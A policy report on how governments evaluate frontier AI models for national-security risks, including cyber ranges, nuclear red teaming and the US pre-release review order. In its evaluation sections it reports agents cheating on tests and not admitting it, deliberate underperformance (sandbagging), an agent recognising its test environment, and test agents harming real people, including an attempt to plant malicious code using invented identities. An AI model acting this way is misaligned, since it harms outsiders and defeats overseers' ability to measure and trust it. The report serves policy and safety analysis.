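# The Government's Role in Evaluating Foundation Models: National Security Testing, Its Gaps, and the Risks of Capture and Weak Capacity

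## What a government evaluation of an AI model involves

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The most capable are called frontier models, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several governments have begun testing these models, often before their public release. They mainly test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon.

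Government testers mainly use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, whether or not its developer intends it to. Scores rise with elicitation, which is the tester's effort to get the model's best performance using prompts, tools and computing time. Safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse, lower the score if they interfere with the test. When the concern is a human attacker, testers also consider uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it. A model that answers chemistry questions well can still give a trained chemist almost no uplift.

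### The testers and their agreements

The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By February 2024, it had started testing models before their release. Its early tests covered models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the strength of their safeguards, and how well they work as agents, which use software tools and carry out many steps on their own.

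Its American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from the name, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted. In September 2026 President Trump relabelled artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI use the name CAISI, so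 CAISI is the convenient name for the body at every stage.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Classified work needs other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The European Union's tester, the EU AI Office, is part of the European Commission and has legal authority to supervise general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, while CAISI and UK AISI rely on developers' consent.

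CAISI's first agreements date from 29 August 2024. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and that the institute would work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the government had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

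NIST reported in its May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that remained unreleased. It did not name the models. The number shows that testing had become routine, but not how thorough any one test was.

The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across government take part. Those evaluators meet in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the taskforce to November 2024 and lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026,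 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests together, and jointly assess risks in fields from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

### From agreement to decision

An evaluation of most frontier models starts with the developer's consent. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their parameters. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its public release. When consent is needed, the developer and the testers have to agree on which version the testers get, how early they get it, and how much of its workings they may see. Any of these terms can undermine the result. Developers keep training a model after they hand over a copy, so testers may examine one checkpoint (a version saved during training) while customers later receive a stronger one. Testers may also get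 only partial access. In one analysis of how models reason about breaking the rules of a test, UK AISI had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their written reasoning.

Test results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Testing with safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while reducing or removing them shows what the model itself can do, and so what an attacker might reach after getting round the filters. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. They do so because a refusal looks just like a failure in a table of scores. UK AISI staff reviewed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals among the faults. In the tests behind UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading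 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Scores obtained with the filters off do not describe the product on sale.

Testing a model with its filters removed can itself do harm. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, across several models, with developers' filters off and the internet open. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. It has since tightened its controls on internet access. Cutting off that access makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker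 would have it.

Someone also has to choose which threat to test. CAISI's instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but these categories are too broad to test. Testers need to decide who the attacker is, what he already has and what he wants from the model. Even a careful test is of little use if it assumes the wrong attacker. Results for one threat also don't carry over to another, and UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber findings.

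Next the testers build tasks. In cybersecurity these are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. UK AISI has a suite of 96 such tasks at four levels, from ones that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten or more years of experience. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI had timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six every time. When a model does that, the test can show only that its ability is at least that high.

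Elicitation is probably the step at which a government can most easily mislead itself, because a low score can come from either an incapable model or too small a testing budget. Testers cap the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The study also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to 14 hours. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps when a model can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack.

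A score may also be too low because the model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting it. Sandbagging is a greater concern if models can tell a test from real use. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent it had placed in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

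Tests are scored by whether the model returns the flag, but the result can mislead in either direction. A software bug can make a capable agent fail, and the pass rate alone will not reveal it. An agent can also get the flag without demonstrating the skill being tested, such as by finding a published solution online or attacking the software that runs the test. UK AISI calls this cheating, without implying an intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model in the analysis attempted it some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, not only successes, and include only those that an automated monitor caught.

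Models that cheated did not reliably admit it when asked, so UK AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand. To the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated a published result. That assurance is reasonable, but it is impossible to prove. Reading the records is also slow, and UK AISI expects to do it less well if developers release models faster.

The final stage is the report and the decisions that follow from it. A useful report gives the score along with the checkpoint tested, the state of the safeguards and the token budget. UK AISI would like evaluators to publish performance across the whole range of budgets, because a single score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising with budget. A developer can respond by strengthening its filters or holding the model back, and NIST describes the hoped-for result of CAISI's agreements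 as "voluntary product improvements". Officials can warn the people who defend networks, which in Britain is the job of the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, a finding about cyber capability may also affect whether a model passes the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. The most common error at this stage is for readers to assume that a model cannot do something because the testers did not see it.

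### "The Last Ones"

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

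Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps and take over the network. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

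The rise from three successes to six, in ten attempts each, is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, because ten attempts are few. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would split the nine at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. A second test range, "Cooling Tower", gives some further support for a real improvement. It imitates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how it would perform against industrial systems.

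The small sample hardly matters for showing whether a model can do this at all, because one clean success is enough. Elicitation, however, matters a great deal. No model that UK AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported in good faith that no model could complete the attack. In April, performance was still improving when the runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens.

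The test supports a narrower conclusion about real attacks than the headline number suggests. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. The test did not include gaining that access. The network had no defenders and lacked the usual defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

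On the range, a failed attempt costs only money, so an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one takeover. But in a company with a competent security team, the first failure might get the intruder thrown out. The range therefore cannot show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, as UK AISI acknowledged. It also does not measure uplift, because no human attackers took part, with or without the model.

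Some of the errors make the measured success rate too low. A patient attacker could use more than 100 million tokens, or step in when the model got stuck, and either would probably raise the rate.

The range is becoming less useful as a test. By July 2026, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, held the top places on it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. UK AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and it is building new ones with active defenders.

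## Arguments for and against governments testing models themselves

Tests like UK AISI's cyber ranges are slow to build, hard to interpret and soon out of date. Developers already test their own models, and private evaluators test some of them too. A government that wants to run its own tests therefore needs a reason to think the existing tests are not enough.

Before governments began testing models, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged them to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, much as they already measure inflation and traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They complained that officials learned about AI too slowly, mostly by calling experts together when a problem came up. They predicted that if nothing changed, companies would release systems that harmed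 others, surprised governments would pass hurried laws, and industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

Proponents wanted governments to do the central testing work themselves. Staff who worked closely with policymakers would measure what decisions required, and the public service would gain people who understood the technology. Officials could also reuse their tools instead of depending on contractors. NIST had set a precedent in 2019, when it evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups.

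Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials examine what any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. Today's testing goes well beyond this proposal, since CAISI receives unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Justifying this access requires further arguments about secrets that only the state holds and dangers that may begin the day a model is released.

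### Nuclear secrets

Governments have the clearest advantage in testing models for nuclear weapons risks. A tester has to know a good deal about building a bomb to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and American law restricts much of that knowledge to people with security clearances. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives this as the reason a private company would struggle to evaluate the danger alone.

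Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the agency's experts began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, which means trying to make it misbehave. They worked in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a conversation about making weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

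Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic couldn't show the NNSA its users' real conversations, so it generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and got 96.2% right overall.

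Together these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons, leaving about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. Even with no errors on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a low rate matters because real attempts are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attempt. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic had to review several flagged conversations together to recognise them as harmless. The NNSA could identify dangerous prompts, but neither it nor Anthropic had foreseen everything that ordinary people would ask.

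The NNSA's testing came first and informed its list, so the agency could not have handed over the same list and left all the testing to others. The government could, however, give private testers security clearances. In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, expected private auditors to find classified information "more cumbersome" to obtain than a government tester would, but that would not rule out access. Even with clearances, private testers would probably need weapons scientists to say which answers mattered, and most such scientists in the United States work for the government or its laboratories.

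The argument for government testing is strong for nuclear weapons, but it weakens where the relevant knowledge lies outside government. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities through its own tests. In biology, much of the worrying information is already on the internet, and the hard part is the laboratory work. In both fields, the state can still provide intelligence about who is trying to do what, which helps testers prepare for the right attacker.

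### Costs to outsiders

If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on finding such dangers. It may even prefer not to look for them. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. A company that built the best possible hacking system around its own model might find that the system worked and that no change to the model could prevent this use. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks.

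Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks companies have enough reason to act responsibly. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, points out that Anthropic discovered the danger of Mythos Preview, kept the model from the public without a government order, and gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences. Lyons expects reputation and commercial interest to lead to more such restraint, and lawsuits to punish companies that fall short. Court cases would gradually show which design choices cause injury, and industry standards could develop from them.

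Anthropic's restraint is evidence for this view, but it is one company's decision about one model, and OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Lawsuits have a more basic weakness. They come after the harm, the victim has to trace the attack to a particular model, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough attack.

The argument that a model's harms fall partly on people other than its developer supports testing by someone other than the developer, but that tester could be a private body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in June 2026, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Both companies would be subject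 to the testing they recommended.

### Comparison and early warning

CAISI can give the same tasks and the same computing budget to models from all five laboratories that have signed agreements with it. Companies' own reports rarely allow readers to compare models this way, because each company chooses its own tests.

The dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5 shows why government testing matters. In June 2026 the US government restricted the model after another company reported a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards. Sexton objects that nobody had found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was not restricted. His evidence that the two were similar is a software company's comparison of how well they write code. Results from a common security test would have been much better evidence, whether or not they supported Sexton's objection.

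A private evaluator could make the same comparison if the companies gave it the same access. An unpublished government comparison can help officials treat companies alike, but customers can't use it to choose a safer product, as Whittlestone and Clark hoped they would, and outsiders can't check it. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

Early warning is a better reason for the state to test before release. Ball and Frazier (2026) observe in *Kicking the Tires* that laboratories understand what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against them do. They propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found serious hacking ability, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA's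 director could then decide whether a significant incident was about to happen and, if so, draw on a federal fund to help local governments, companies and others find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

Advance warning may also prevent a panicked government response. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, some officials suggested highly restrictive licensing once they understood what Mythos could do. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must with medicines. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* also says the government was caught off guard, and partly blames its decision in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It calls for more institutional capacity, so there is support for some public expertise even at a free-market institute.

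It is less clear what officials would do with the warning. One critic, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model safer in 30 days. That is probably right, but repairing other people's computers would be a more useful way to spend the time. It is uncertain how much of that work would get done. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warn that hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, and that giving them a powerful model will not by itself make them secure.

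Governments could also get warning of dangers without running tests, by requiring developers to report what they find. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers. Reporting could cover models that companies use only internally, which a test tied to public release would miss. But a company can report only what it looked for, and officials need enough skill to notice what is missing. Running some tests themselves is one way to build that skill.

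### False assurance

Lyons's main objection to government vetting rests on the distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which can't. A drug has fixed chemical properties, so its dangers, however complicated, are limited and measurable. A language model can receive an almost endless variety of inputs, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail or give their odds. Even developers with full access to their models can't stop them from inventing facts. Lyons doubts that a government could do better, and concludes that a certificate of safety would give "at most a false sense of security".

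Supporters of testing concede much of this. *The Closing Window* says that the study of AI threats is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Sexton, who wants testing to be compulsory, calls a judgment that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Theo Bearman of IAPS says some outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

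The comparison with invented facts is weaker than it looks, because removing a fault from every possible conversation is far harder than finding out whether a model has a particular ability. A single success was enough to prove that Mythos Preview could take over UK AISI's test network. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that hacking ability is a testable criterion and much less contested than whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

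The objection therefore undermines a passing result much more than a failing one. It also applies to private testers, who use the same immature methods. An official pass may be more misleading than a private one, because customers and courts are likely to give it more weight. A government can reduce that danger by publishing what it measured, such as that a model failed a named task with a stated token budget, and by declining to call any model safe. Lyons's argument is a good reason for governments never to certify a model as safe, but it doesn't show that their measurements are worthless.

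### Delay and licensing

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argues that the United States can't risk waiting. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts". The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) cites new aircraft, whose federal safety reviews take five to nine years.

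Nobody involved has proposed anything like that for AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for the government to have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. If Sacks's estimate is right, 30 days is still between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead, so he has a point. But if developers keep training the next model during the wait, every release comes a month late, and the delay doesn't grow with each new model.

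An open-ended wait would be worse, because companies can't plan around it. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which the company then planned to release in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A deadline would limit the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI must test each model, but the developer may release it if CAISI doesn't finish in time. However, an understaffed tester could repeatedly miss its deadlines, which would leave the requirement with little effect. Bearman wants longer access because short tests are less conclusive. Testers could start earlier in a model's development, but they would then examine a version that differs from the one customers get.

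Sacks also worried that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing requirement. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that he told Trump so shortly before the order, after indicating that he would not oppose the testing plan. The order's drafters expected this objection, and in Section 3(c), which Lawfare quotes, they denied any intention to create a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both.

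The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that no single step had created a licensing regime "but together they amount to one". In May, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had recommended voluntary testing as the best way to prevent a compulsory scheme. In a later essay quoted by SmarterX, Ball similarly described the order's programme as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

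The fullest version of this complaint is *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an open one. He finds faults in the Food and Drug Administration, but it has to base its decisions on technical grounds and follow an established process, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately, with no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials may do.

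Sexton's criticism of the secrecy is convincing, but his own account doesn't support his inference that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. He reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that it was safe. Cooperating failed to protect the company, but that doesn't show that companies are punished for refusing. The restriction didn't result from the tests either, since Sexton reports that the other company took the jailbreak to officials who had played no part in the earlier evaluations. The government already had its power over exports and could have used it even if CAISI had never existed.

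Pre-release testing can still make such power easier to use, because the government has the model while the company is waiting to earn money from it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration could use that wait to extract concessions, perhaps including limits on what a model may say. By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained a government "nod" before the wide release of their latest models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The habit of waiting for a nod is some evidence for Sacks's prediction, although voluntary testing did not cause the Fable 5 order.

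### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions about misuse have no answer until somebody specifies how people will use the model. Better tests would not solve this problem. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology.

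*AI safety is not a model property* concludes that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. It also argues that testers should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. It allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful.

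Models have also changed since 2024. In phishing, the model supplies text and a person does the rest. On UK AISI's test networks, the model carries out the attack itself, so more of the danger comes from its ability. The danger still depends on context, since many real networks have defenders.

The essay also leaves more room for testing than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using a model to automate a complex cyberattack from beginning to end. UK AISI's ranges come close to testing for that. Narayanan and Kapoor would have third parties lead the work, but they warn that those need watching too, because a small number of like-minded organisations had funded much of the early research on AI and biological weapons. Their argument is strong against declaring a model safe or unsafe based on a test,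 but much weaker against testing to find out what the model can do.

### Measuring, standards, requirements and release

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four separate jobs as one. A government can measure what models do, set standards for testing, require others to run tests, or decide whether a company may release a model, and it can do any of these without the rest. In American car safety, for example, the Associated Press describes a federal agency that crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers certify their own compliance and need no federal approval before they sell a new car model, though Sexton lists cars among the products that the country vets before they reach the public.

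Measuring models has the best support. The arguments about nuclear risk, comparison and early warning all apply to it directly. Delay is a minor objection, because officials can measure a model without delaying its release. Measurement could still give false assurance if readers treat a low score as a pass.

The immaturity of the science is a bigger problem for standards. Whittlestone and Clark feared that without active government involvement, companies would shape the standards and assess their own work. But a fixed pass mark can go out of date in months, as UK AISI's cyber ranges did. Rules about what a test report must disclose should last longer. They would also leave companies free to build different products, which Lyons fears licensing would prevent.

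The argument that untested models could harm people outside the company mainly supports governments requiring others to test models. It gives a reason to override a developer's choice not to test, which a voluntary scheme can't do because companies can leave it at any time. Lyons's best objection is that a broad requirement could protect the firms it was meant to control, since OpenAI can absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than a new company can. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would reduce this problem, but it would still burden a small company that built one. Private testers would also need the government's help with nuclear questions.

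Letting the government decide whether a model can be released attracts nearly all the objections, including delay, licensing and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. The argument for it is that some harms are irreversible, and a warning is of little use to a government that can't act on it. Sexton adds that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law with published criteria and time limits would restrain it. That is a good argument for limiting the power to block a release, but not for requiring permission for every model. A test that shows a model taking over a network can justify holding that model back for a while, but a permit system would have to rely far more often on tests that found nothing, which are the results current science supports least.

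## How the United States reviews models before release

The United States has no formal permit system for AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. He had planned to sign an order in May but backed off after technology billionaires lobbied him, according to Fortune. The June order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details, and the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 before the agencies had finished.

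### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security in charge of the review. The Defense Secretary works through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary through the director of CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and CAISI's name does not appear in the order.

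These officials first have to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define those capabilities or set a score.

A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides in consultation with the National Cyber Director (the White House's head of cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The order gives none of the officials consulted a veto and sets no deadline for the decision.

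If the model is covered, the developer can then give the government 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model. The public gets it later still, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also leaves open what officials will do with the model during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the period as a chance to examine new systems. But section 2 of the order asks officials to help federal agencies, local authorities and rural hospitals use covered models for defence, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. The government could therefore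 both test a model and be one of its first users. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, but leaves their content to the voluntary framework.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to give defenders a head start. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance, and permits.

Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, led by the Treasury, to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. Without that coordination, ten companies using the same new model could all report the same flaw to one overworked maintainer. But the clearinghouse's collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for spies. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally about gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal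 systems.

### The administration's reasons

The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and an acknowledgement that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. A voluntary review is a compromise between limiting regulation and addressing those concerns. It also lets the administration act without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

The administration's main fear is foreign misuse. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China or Russia could exploit advanced models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The comparison helps explain the secrecy, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the order, which tries to spread covered models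 among defenders because a model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner repair it.

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark has to be classified or why the NSA's director makes the decision, though there are plausible reasons for both. The NSA knows a great deal about how states break into networks. A published benchmark could let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and it might show foreign governments which attacks worry American officials most. These risks are good reasons to hide the test tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the timetable or the qualifications for becoming a partner.

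### The framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which gave no details of the framework's contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios's reporting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the three companies had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

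The White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had not published the framework by 10 September, and its secrecy has led to a lawsuit. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on the June order to understand the procedure.

OpenAI is the only named participant in the framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra (CBS News, 2026). His statement is evidence that a leading developer took part, but it doesn't establish whether the NSA's director declared Astra a covered model, how long the government had it or what the testers found.

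The framework is separate from the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September, which concerns the companies' own controls. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Weak points

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch mistakes. The order's wording makes the problem worse because the sentence giving the director power over "such a determination" comes straight after a clause about the threshold, so the phrase could refer to setting the threshold,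 judging a model or both.

A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, and one set too high would miss dangerous ones. Outsiders could not easily detect either mistake. The NSA needs accurate tests for its defensive work, but it could also use powerful hacking models to spy, and a low threshold would bring it more of them. The officials the director consults are a partial check, although they all work for the same president. Liu proposes adding outside assessors.

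The government also hasn't published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters commercially because a partner can use a stronger model and repair its systems before its competitors do. A bank that isn't chosen can't cite a published standard if it complains. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Officials would still have some discretion, but applicants could see whether officials had followed the criteria.

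Companies also don't have to disclose that they took part or what the review found. Outsiders therefore can't count how many eligible models went unreviewed, which makes it hard to judge the scheme as a whole.

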